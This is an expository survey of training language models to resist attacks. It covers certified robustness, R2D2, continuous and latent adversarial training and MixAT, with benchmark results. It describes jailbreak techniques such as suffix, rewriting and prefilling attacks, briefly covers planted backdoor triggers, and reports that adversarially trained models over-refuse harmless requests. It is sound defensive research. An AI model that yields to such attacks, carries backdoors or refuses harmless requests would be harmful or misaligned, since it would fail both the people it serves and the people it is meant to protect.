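# Training language models to meet specified constraints: adversarial training and robustness by construction

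## What it means to train a model to meet a specification

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, of which a large model has billions. A training algorithm adjusts these parameters to reduce the model's average error over a large collection of examples. Developers then measure this error again on examples the model has not seen. Training a model to meet a specification adds a stricter requirement that the output satisfy a stated condition for every input in a stated set, including those on which the model does worst. Most methods for this began in research on image classifiers in the 2010s. Researchers applied them to small text classifiers around 2019 and to chat models a few years later.

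The word "specification" comes from software engineering. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a research programme at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that borrowed the programmer's definition of a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's intended functionality. A network can pass its test set and still have many bugs, because a test set is only a sample of the possible inputs. The programme named three tasks. Testing means searching for inputs on which a model violates its specification. Training means changing the learning algorithm so that the model satisfies the specification as well as fitting the data. Proving means showing mathematically that no input covered by the specification can produce a violation. In practice the tasks overlap, since many training methods search for violations or run a proof-like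 calculation at every training step.

Chip designers have long worked with specifications. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual way to check whether a system meets one. A verification program takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check, and returns either yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, typically with a counterexample. The paper also describes a more ambitious ideal, "correct-by-construction" design, in which the design process ensures that the finished system satisfies the specification. Training for a specification is the nearest equivalent to this for a neural network, whose behaviour nobody writes by hand.

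### Average and worst case

A good average score is weak evidence about the worst case. Kohli and colleagues describe an image classifier that recognises a sloth with over 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, too small for a person to notice, it classifies the image as a race car with over 99% confidence. Text models fail in a similar way. In the experiments of *SAFER* (2020), BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91% accuracy. When an attack program replaced words in those reviews, accuracy fell to 20.1%.

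One might reply that most users are not attackers. But rare failures also turn up by themselves when enough people use a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that safety tests contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. If query $i$ produces a forbidden output with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one such output in $n$ queries is

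$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, while a billion queries will cause about a thousand failures. Jones and colleagues forecast some of this risk by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk of the worst query among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. Such forecasts can help developers decide whether to release a model, but they assume that the test queries resemble the ones users will send.

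Current models show the same gap on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that most people find simple. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. The researchers had chosen questions that some model had already failed, so the figures do not describe everyday use. But they did not search for the worst wording, and a deliberate search usually lowers scores further. When DeepMind searched for 3D mazes that navigation agents would fail, it discovered surprisingly simple ones in which agents with human-level average scores never found the goal.

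### How a transformer turns text into an output

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of numbers that represents it. Tokens are discrete, but a vector can lie anywhere between the embeddings of two tokens, such as "good" and "great". Some training methods exploit this by altering the embeddings directly, a change known as a continuous perturbation.

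Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For a given token, the model computes a score for each token it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes information from those tokens using those weights. The feed-forward part then takes the vector at each position separately, multiplies it by a matrix of parameters, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model produces raw scores called logits. A chat model has one logit for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A classifier has one logit per label and returns the label with the highest logit.

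### Writing the requirement down

Let $x$ be an input and $f_\theta$ a model with parameters $\theta$. The perturbation set $S(x)$ contains all the altered versions of $x$ against which the requirement must hold, usually along with $x$ itself, and $A(x)$ contains the outputs that the designers allow. The specification is then

$$f_\theta(x') \in A(x)\quad\text{for all } x' \in S(x).$$

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, studied a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. $S(x)$ holds every version of a sentence with up to three typos, each replacing a character with its neighbour on the keyboard. An output is allowed if the correct label's logit is at least as high as the other label's. The sentence "you 've seen them a million times" has 2,951 such versions, few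 enough to check one by one. The sets are far larger in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), where an attacker can replace every word of a film review with a similar word. The median review in their data had $10^{31}$ versions.

Training needs a number to reduce, so the yes-or-no condition becomes a loss $L$, which is high when the output is badly wrong. The robust loss is the largest loss the model suffers anywhere in the perturbation set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave what became the standard objective for training against it, here in the same notation, with $y$ as the correct answer:

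$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the version of $x$ that does the most damage, and the developer solves the outer minimum by finding parameters that keep this worst-case damage as low as possible. Ordinary training is the special case in which $S(x)$ contains only $x$. Mądry and colleagues stress that, under this formulation, the developer first states which attacks the model should withstand and then looks for a training method, instead of patching the model against known attacks.

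Even this objective takes the maximum only over the versions of each example and then averages over examples, so a low overall value can hide a few examples with a high robust loss. In practice, developers also have only a finite training set. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves a serious gap for chat models, because a training set can miss whole ways of phrasing a request, such as putting it in the past tense.

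### Attacks give an upper limit and proofs a lower one

The relevant measure for a classifier is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model is correct on every version in the perturbation set. Nobody can compute this directly when a review has $10^{31}$ versions, so an attack tries only some of them. If one fools the model, the model is not robust on that input, but if none does, a better attack might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

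A proof works from the other side. It computes a number $U(x)$ that the robust loss cannot exceed, usually by reasoning about a larger and simpler set of possibilities that contains all the real ones. If $U(x)$ is low enough to rule out an error, the model has a certificate for that input, meaning a proof that it meets the specification on all of $S(x)$. If $U(x)$ is too high, the model may be robust anyway. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the model is correct and has a certificate, is therefore a lower limit:

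$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Jia and colleagues measured both limits on 1,000 film reviews. Their attack was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly modifies and combines them. Their proofs used interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit for every activation through the network. These are the results for a convolutional network, an older and simpler design than a transformer:

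| Training method | Certified accuracy (lower limit) | Accuracy under attack (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Random word substitutions added to the data | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Training on the proven bound | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The true worst-case accuracy of the network trained on the proven bound is known to within a range of 0.8 percentage points, while that of the network trained on random substitutions could be almost anywhere between 0 and 35%. However, training on the bound lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training.

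Huang and colleagues could measure how much an attack overestimates robustness because their perturbation sets were small enough to enumerate. One of their networks, trained on typos found by an attack called HotFlip, scored 74.9% against HotFlip but only 25.8% when they checked every permitted combination of typos. The same attack had supplied both the training examples and the test, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The size of the set seems to matter too. Some sentences had over 1.4 million versions with typos, but none had more than 5,136 with synonym swaps. For synonym swaps, the scores were 76.8% against the attack and 74.6% when every version was checked. A network trained on proven bounds scored 73.1% against typos on both tests.

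A verification method is sound if it never certifies a model that violates the specification, and complete if it also certifies every model that satisfies it. Complete methods amount to an exhaustive search for the worst case and scale badly. The methods fast enough to use during training, including interval bound propagation, are sound but incomplete, so a model they fail to certify may still satisfy the specification.

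Certificates can also be trivially easy to get. A classifier that gives every input the same label never changes its answer, whatever an attacker does, so certified accuracy means little without the accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports training runs that came close to producing such a classifier. One network classified only 51.9% of documents correctly, and its certified share stayed near that figure for texts of every length.

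### Unchanged labels and forbidden outputs

So far the specification has been that a label should stay the same under small edits. For chat models, however, Hu and colleagues say the central requirement is output safety, meaning that the model should not produce harmful content, whatever the prompt. In the notation above, $A$ becomes the set of harmless responses and $S$ becomes the set of all token sequences that fit into the model's input. Neither depends on a particular starting text $x$.

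This removes the reason for keeping the perturbation set small. A classifier should change its answer when someone replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so its specification makes sense only for edits that preserve the meaning. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that limiting the size of the edits was never enough for real security but gave researchers a common problem on which to compare methods. A specification that forbids certain outputs has no such limit, so any input that produces a forbidden output counts as a violation, whether it uses role-play, a long conversation or a string of gibberish at the end of a request.

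Proofs already cover $10^{31}$ versions of a film review, so the number of prompts is not the main obstacle. Those proofs work because the permitted substitutes for a word can have similar embeddings, so a fairly narrow range of numbers covers them all. If any token may appear anywhere, the range has to cover the whole vocabulary at every position, and the resulting bound on a useful model's output would almost certainly be too loose to exclude anything.

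Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition either. In practice a judge, often another language model, decides whether a response is harmful, so any measurement is only as accurate as the judge. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is little hope of principled defences for chat models. This seems right for harm in general, but less clearly right for narrower conditions that a program can check, such as never printing a particular password.

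Research on chat models therefore relies mostly on the attack success rate, the share of test behaviours for which an attack obtains the forbidden output. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, computes it for a single behaviour $y$ by generating $N$ prompts $x_i$, running the model $f$ on each, and letting a classifier $c$ mark the response as 1 for success or 0 for failure:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big).$$

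Published attack success rates are hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly the rate depends on the number of attempts. If a request succeeds 1% of the time and an attacker may try 392 times, as in one study they examine, at least one attempt succeeds with probability $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. They also sent 160 requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, 50 times each at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The rate originally reported for the request set was 31%, with one answer per request. They also point out that many of the requests were not clearly harmful.

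The measured failure rate also depends on the judge. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. Some judges are crude. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reproduces a list of phrases for detecting refusals that includes "never" and "is not", so a detailed harmful answer containing "never" would count as a failed attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to state whether success means a policy violation, a missing refusal, useful help or a completed task, and whether a percentage counts answers or requests.

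Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. If an attack elicits 10% of the forbidden behaviours, the model is vulnerable on at least 10% of them and possibly on all. A proof provided an upper bound for the film-review classifiers, but nothing comparable exists for the general safety of a chat model.

### What each family of methods promises

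Training methods differ in the guarantees they provide. Adversarial training searches for damaging inputs and updates the model on what it finds. The model should then resist attacks similar to that search, but there is no guarantee beyond them. Certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the robust loss and gives a certificate for each input on which the bound is tight enough. Restricting the architecture can give a Lipschitz bound, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. The bound holds whatever parameters training produces, but it helps only if a small distance between inputs corresponds to a harmless edit. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over the model's outputs on many randomly altered copies of an input. It needs no access to the inside of the model, but each prediction requires many runs, and the certificate usually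 holds with high probability instead of certainty. Developers can also write a constraint into the training objective, such as keeping the average rate of harmful responses below a threshold, and check it afterwards with a statistical test. This can handle conditions as loose as "harmful", provided that a judge can score them, but the constraint applies only to an average over some distribution of prompts, so the model can still fail on an individual prompt.

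## Adversarial training: finding the worst input and training on it

Adversarial training approximately minimizes the robust loss by running an attack at each training step and updating the model on the input the attack finds. Language models need a different attack from those used on image classifiers. It must be fast enough to run thousands of times and still resemble what attackers do.

### The training loop

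For an image classifier, the loop runs as follows:

1. Take a training image $x$ with its correct label $y$, and start from a small random change $\delta$ to the pixels.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$. For every pixel, this gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If $\delta$ is now larger than a limit $\epsilon$, scale it back to the limit.
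4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, often about ten.
5. Update the parameters to lower the loss on $x+\delta$, and move on to the next image.

With step size $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ for the scaling back, one search step is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right),\qquad g_t=\nabla_\delta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),\,y\big).$$

This procedure is called projected gradient descent, although here it increases the loss. Each search step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so training with a ten-step search takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The search also has to start again after every update, because the input change that raised the loss most under the old parameters may be harmless under the new ones.

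Because a search of this kind can miss the worst input, adversarial training produces no certificate.

### From pixels to word embeddings

Step 3 depends on being able to change the input slightly. A pixel can become half a percent brighter, but a token can only be replaced with a different token. Each token is a position in a list, often written as a vector with a single 1 and thousands of zeros. One can still compute a gradient for this vector, but it describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. The search can use the gradient to choose promising replacements, but then has to test each one by running the model. It cannot test every combination, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about $10^{90}$ different strings of 20 tokens could follow a request.

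Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, avoided this problem by perturbing the embeddings. Their classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. Let $s$ be the embeddings of all the words in a text, joined into one long vector. The search takes a single step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the probability of the correct label fastest:

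$$r_{\text{adv}}=-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s\log p_\theta(y\mid s).$$

Training could make this search ineffective without making the model more robust, because a change of length $\epsilon$ would no longer matter if all the embeddings became very large. Miyato and colleagues therefore normalised the embeddings by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, both calculated with each word weighted by its frequency.

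On a standard set of film reviews, adversarial training lowered the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random changes to the embeddings lowered it only to 7.20%. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so random noise hardly affects the loss. Another variant did best, with an error rate of 5.91%. It uses the change that most alters the model's own prediction, which can be found without labels, so the researchers could train on unlabelled reviews too.

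The embeddings also improved. Ordinary training gives "good" and "bad" similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences. "Bad" was the third closest word to "good" before adversarial training and the nineteenth after it. This makes sense, since a small change to an embedding should no longer turn a good review into a bad one.

Miyato and colleagues wanted a classifier that made fewer mistakes on ordinary text. They did not present the method as a defence, because the altered embeddings match no real word and an attacker who can only type text has no access to them. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) had the same aim when they brought the idea to transformers in *FreeLB*. Their search takes several steps. At each step, the backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings also gives the gradient for the parameters with almost no extra computation, so they averaged the parameter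 gradients from all the steps and updated the model once. The average score of BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large rose from 88.5 to 88.8. Image classifiers, by contrast, usually lose accuracy on ordinary inputs when trained adversarially.

Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can alter embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only alter text. This is true if the changes can be any size. But with a small limit $\epsilon$, the permitted region around a word's embedding may contain no other word, and it never contains a longer text. It was therefore still unclear whether training on small embedding changes protects a model against real text attacks.

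### Searching over real text: R2D2

The most direct way to defend a chat model is to run a real text attack inside the training loop. *HarmBench* introduced a method that does this, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), along with its benchmark. R2D2's inner search is a suffix attack, which adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. Running the attack from scratch took 20 minutes per request on a 7-billion-parameter model, far too slow for a loop with hundreds of updates.

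R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests throughout training. At each update it draws eight of them, improves each suffix with five search steps against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Even with this shortcut, 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100 data-centre processors.

The suffix attack succeeded against the resulting model on 5.9% of behaviours, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The model was also more robust than Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model without R2D2, against every attack in the benchmark. The improvement was smaller for attacks that did not resemble the one used in training. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, while a standard chat model from the same family scored 6.5.

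These figures don't reflect how often the R2D2 model refused harmless requests, which was a serious problem. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style as the harmful ones in the training data, and R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It had learned, in part, to refuse commands. Common tests of knowledge hadn't revealed this because evaluators usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation, and the model refused much less often without it.

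### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the search over text with a search over embeddings. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of the request. The search looks for the change that makes this harmful answer most likely, while keeping the change to each token's embedding below $\epsilon$:

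$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big).$$

This is a targeted search. The search for an image classifier moves away from the correct label and accepts any error, while this one moves towards a specific forbidden output. It takes ten gradient steps. For the models with 7 billion parameters, $\epsilon$ was between 5% and 7.5% of the average size of an embedding. The outer step then minimises a sum of three terms, which appear here without their weights:

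$$\underbrace{-\log p_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta\big(y_u\mid x_u\big)}_{\text{utility}}$$

Here $x_u$ is an ordinary request and $y_u$ is a good answer to it. This method is called continuous adversarial training (CAT). R2D2 uses the same three terms, except that its away term is slightly different.

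The toward term raises the probability of the refusal while the request is under attack. Without it, the model would learn only to avoid one particular harmful answer, and it could still give another or produce nonsense.

The away term lowers the probability of every token in the harmful answer, including the later ones. The toward term also makes a harmful answer less likely to begin, since a more likely refusal leaves less probability for everything else. But a chat model writes one token at a time, and the toward term trains it only on the words of the refusal. If an attack gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the toward term does not make the rest of that answer less likely.

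The away term can also harm the model, because training can keep reducing the logarithm of a probability without limit. In early experiments this term tended to dominate, and models trained too far on it stopped answering ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore clamped both the toward and the away term at a threshold, beyond which further progress barely lowers the loss.

The utility term keeps the model from satisfying the other two terms by simply refusing every request. Training used seven ordinary conversations for each harmful request. Some later methods instead penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities on ordinary requests have moved from those of the original model. This keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour without training it to imitate a new set of answers.

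The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations at all. It adapts preference optimisation, a common way to train chat models on pairs of better and worse answers. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the original model, and define

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}.$$

The quantity $h$ measures, on a log scale, how much higher the odds of refusing over complying are for the trained model under attack than for the original model on the plain request. CAPO minimises $\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, where $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. With $\beta=0.25$, the target is $h=2$, which means the odds are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as high. The loss penalises overshooting the target as much as undershooting it, so minimising it does not push the harmful answer's probability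 down indefinitely. The comparison with the original model has a similar effect to a KL penalty and helps keep the trained model from refusing everything.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested these methods on small open models, using 40 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the last two columns give attack success rates:

| Model | Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Suffix attack | Automated rewriting |
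|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Original | 38.9% | 100% | 70% | 27.5% |
| | CAT | 38.3% | 100% | 5% | 15% |
| | CAPO | 37.5% | 100% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | Original | 69.4% | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| | CAT | 67.3% | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| | CAPO | 67.2% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 54.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| | CAT | 50.7% | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

Training on embedding changes clearly helped against attacks that use real text. The suffix attack became much less successful on all three models, though none had been trained on one. Rewriting attacks, in which another language model rephrases the request, were a harder test, and CAT barely helped Mistral against them. With 40 behaviours, each success changes a figure by 2.5 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

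The search was essential. Training Gemma with the CAPO loss but without any attack lowered the success rate of the suffix attack by only 2.5 points. Training with a single search step instead of ten lowered it by 62.5 points, at least as much as the full search did, but with slightly lower test scores. An attack without the limit $\epsilon$, which could change the embeddings by any amount, broke every model, including the adversarially trained ones.

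The researchers estimate that a full R2D2 run needs about 166 million forward and backward passes, compared with 234,000 for CAT and 553,000 for CAPO. The widely repeated claim of 299 times less computation comes from comparing R2D2 with CAPO. However, the estimate assumes 2,000 updates for R2D2, while *HarmBench* gives 500, which would reduce the advantage over R2D2 to about 75 times for CAPO and 180 times for CAT.

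All these losses average over the training examples, so a few requests on which the model remains weak have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed the averaging and left the search as it was. If $L_i$ is the adversarial loss on example $i$, their method minimises

$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

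plus a term that sets $\tau$ during training. When $\tau$ is large this is close to the ordinary average, and when $\tau$ is small it is close to the largest single loss. For CAPO on Mistral 7B, the change reduced the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%. The gains were smaller where the original method had left less to fix. On Llama 3 8B one version of the method stopped every attack in the test, but the model then answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless requests.

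### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the residual stream instead of the embeddings. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its result. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the main argument for this method in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Ordinary safety training often seems to suppress a harmful capability without removing it, and the middle layers represent more abstract features than the embeddings do. Changing those layers may therefore reactivate the capability more directly than any change to the input, so that training can correct the resulting behavior.

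Split the model into a first part $f_\theta$, which turns text into activations, and a second part $g_\theta$, which turns activations into output. With $L$ as the loss for producing a given answer, the search and the update are

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big),\qquad \min_\theta\,L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big).$$

Earlier versions searched for any change that made the good answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues instead searched for changes that produce a specific harmful answer, which worked about as well as the earlier versions against some attacks and much better against others. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers at once. They restricted the perturbation to the positions of the request because the search and the update use different answers.

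On Llama 3 8B, the researchers combined latent and embedding perturbations with refusal training, which uses toward and away terms. Compared with refusal training alone, the success rate fell from 14.3% to 3.3% for automated rewriting and from 13.5% to 6.8% for attacks that write the start of the model's answer. The MMLU score fell from 63.9% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. This comparison doesn't show how much each kind of perturbation contributed. On Llama 2 7B, however, they tested embedding perturbations alone, and adding latent ones gave the best average robustness. The combined method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer processor hours. The two ratios differ because a count of passes ignores how many of them hardware can run in parallel.

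They also used the method against backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that someone plants in a model to appear only after a secret trigger. The developer does not know the trigger, so it is difficult to train on inputs that contain it. Latent perturbations can sometimes produce the behaviour without the trigger, and adding them to preference training made it better at removing the backdoors.

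Others have found the method hard to use. *Latent Personality Alignment* reports that it needs more than 150,000 training examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. Part of the difficulty may be the number of settings, since the developer has to choose which layers to perturb, how large a change to allow at each one and how many search steps to run. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, the researchers perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with 16 search steps for every four parameter updates.

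The search also still takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026), who worked with language models that act as classifiers, estimate that an eight-step search takes about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. Their method runs the search on a copy of the model that omits the quarter of feed-forward neurons that matter least for the loss, then applies the perturbation to the full model. They also trained only a correction to the activations, with 0.0118% as many parameters as the model. Together, these changes cut the computation per update by 29.6% but moderately reduced robustness.

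### Combining paraphrases with continuous changes

An embedding search starts from the plain wording of a harmful request and never moves far from it. A persuasive paraphrase of the same request can have very different embeddings, well outside the region the search covers. Dékány and colleagues (2025), in *MIXAT*, therefore start the search from paraphrases. If $R(x)$ is a set of rewritten versions of the request, the perturbation set becomes

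$$\{E(x')+\delta:\;x'\in R(x),\;\|\delta\|\le\epsilon\}.$$

Half the training batches begin from a paraphrase and half from the plain request. When nearly all began from paraphrases, the model became worse at refusing plain harmful requests. The loss has the same toward, away and utility terms as CAT.

Their evaluation is stricter than the earlier ones. It counts a behaviour as a failure if at least one of the attacks in the test obtains it, which is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. They also measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that look harmful. These are the results for Zephyr 7B, with suffix attacks included in the training for the last row:

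| Training | MMLU | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Behaviours obtained by at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 98.8% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 56.1% | 33.6% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 54.5% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Latent, with KL penalty | 55.4% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Latent, with ordinary conversations | 22.9% | 38.4% | 52.5% |
| MixAT | 55.8% | 74.0% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with suffix attacks | 55.9% | 56.4% | 7.5% |

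Single attacks had low success rates against R2D2 and CAT, but these rates overstated the models' robustness, because at least one attack in the set still succeeded for most of the behaviours. MixAT did far better and refused fewer harmless requests than either. The latent method is hard to tune. One latent model remained almost as vulnerable as the original, and the other did no better than guessing on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test. Dékány and colleagues trained these latent models themselves, so better settings might exist. A Llama 3 8B model released by the method's developers was clearly more robust than the version Dékány and colleagues trained with the public code.

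MixAT also made larger models more robust. At least one attack succeeded on 15% of behaviours for Qwen2.5 14B and 7.5% for Qwen2.5 32B, down from 100% for both original models. But the trained models answered only 40.4% and 47.2% of the XSTest requests, down from about 99%. MixAT's advantage in over-refusal on Zephyr did not hold on the 14B model, where CAT answered more of these requests.

Two further experiments help explain the gains. In one, the model trained on paraphrases and embedding changes in separate batches, so no example combined the two. The worst-case rate on Zephyr rose from 15% to 22.5%, a difference of three behaviours out of 40. In the other, the researchers computed all the attacks in advance against the original model. The worst-case rate for Llama 3 8B rose from 25% to 52.5%, which is strong evidence that the attacks need to adapt as the model changes.

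Dékány and colleagues estimate that training Zephyr costs $192 with R2D2, $20 with CAT, about $8 with latent adversarial training and $11 with MixAT. By these estimates, continuous training costs about a tenth as much as R2D2, so the saving in money is much smaller than the saving in passes. Adding suffix attacks to MixAT raised the cost to about $80.

Developers can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. These methods usually leave the original parameters fixed and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Multiplying the adapter by a number between 0 and 1 gives a model between the original and the adversarially trained version. For MixAT, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 led to many more refusals.

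### Why changing embeddings helps against real text

The experiments show that robustness to embedding changes carries over at least partly to text. In one test, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under a continuous attack and the loss under a suffix attack, though only across a few versions of a single 2-billion-parameter model. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gave the first theoretical account of why this robustness carries over.

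They studied a much simpler problem than refusing harmful requests. The prompt consists of $N$ worked examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and a question $x_q$. Each answer $y_i$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x_i$, with the same hidden weights for every example and the question, and the model must infer the answer to $x_q$ from the examples. The model is a transformer with a single attention layer and no nonlinear functions. It first multiplies each $x_i$ by an embedding matrix $W$. During training, an attacker moves each example's embedding by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, a different attacker changes the last $M$ examples themselves by up to $\rho$ each, which stands in for a suffix attack on the text.

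This model is simple enough to solve. Let the columns of $X$ and $Y$ hold the inputs and answers of the examples, let $\Lambda$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, and let $\Gamma$ be a matrix that depends only on $\Lambda$ and $N$. After training, the model predicts

$$\hat y_q=\frac1N\,YX^\top W^\top\Big(W\Gamma\Lambda W^\top+\operatorname{Tr}(\Lambda)\,\epsilon^2 I\Big)^{-1}W\Lambda x_q.$$

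The radius $\epsilon$ appears only inside the inverse, so a larger value makes the prediction depend less on the examples. Statisticians use the same method in ridge regression to stop a few unusual data points from distorting a result. An attacker who tampers with the examples, in either the embeddings or the inputs, then has less influence on the prediction.

The main theorem bounds the expected error under the test-time attack:

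$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_{i}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which describe how strongly $W$ stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. For a given $W$, the bound falls as $\epsilon$ grows and rises as the attacker controls more examples.

The proof assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution and that training starts from parameters with a special symmetric form. It also assumes that training minimises a simpler upper bound on the adversarial loss, because the loss itself is too hard to analyse, and that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. This last condition fits real models quite well if one treats each token as a vector with one entry per vocabulary item. Less realistically, the attacker can change the inputs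 at test time by any small amount. Real text does not allow this, so the theorem connects two continuous spaces but does not cover discrete changes from one token to another.

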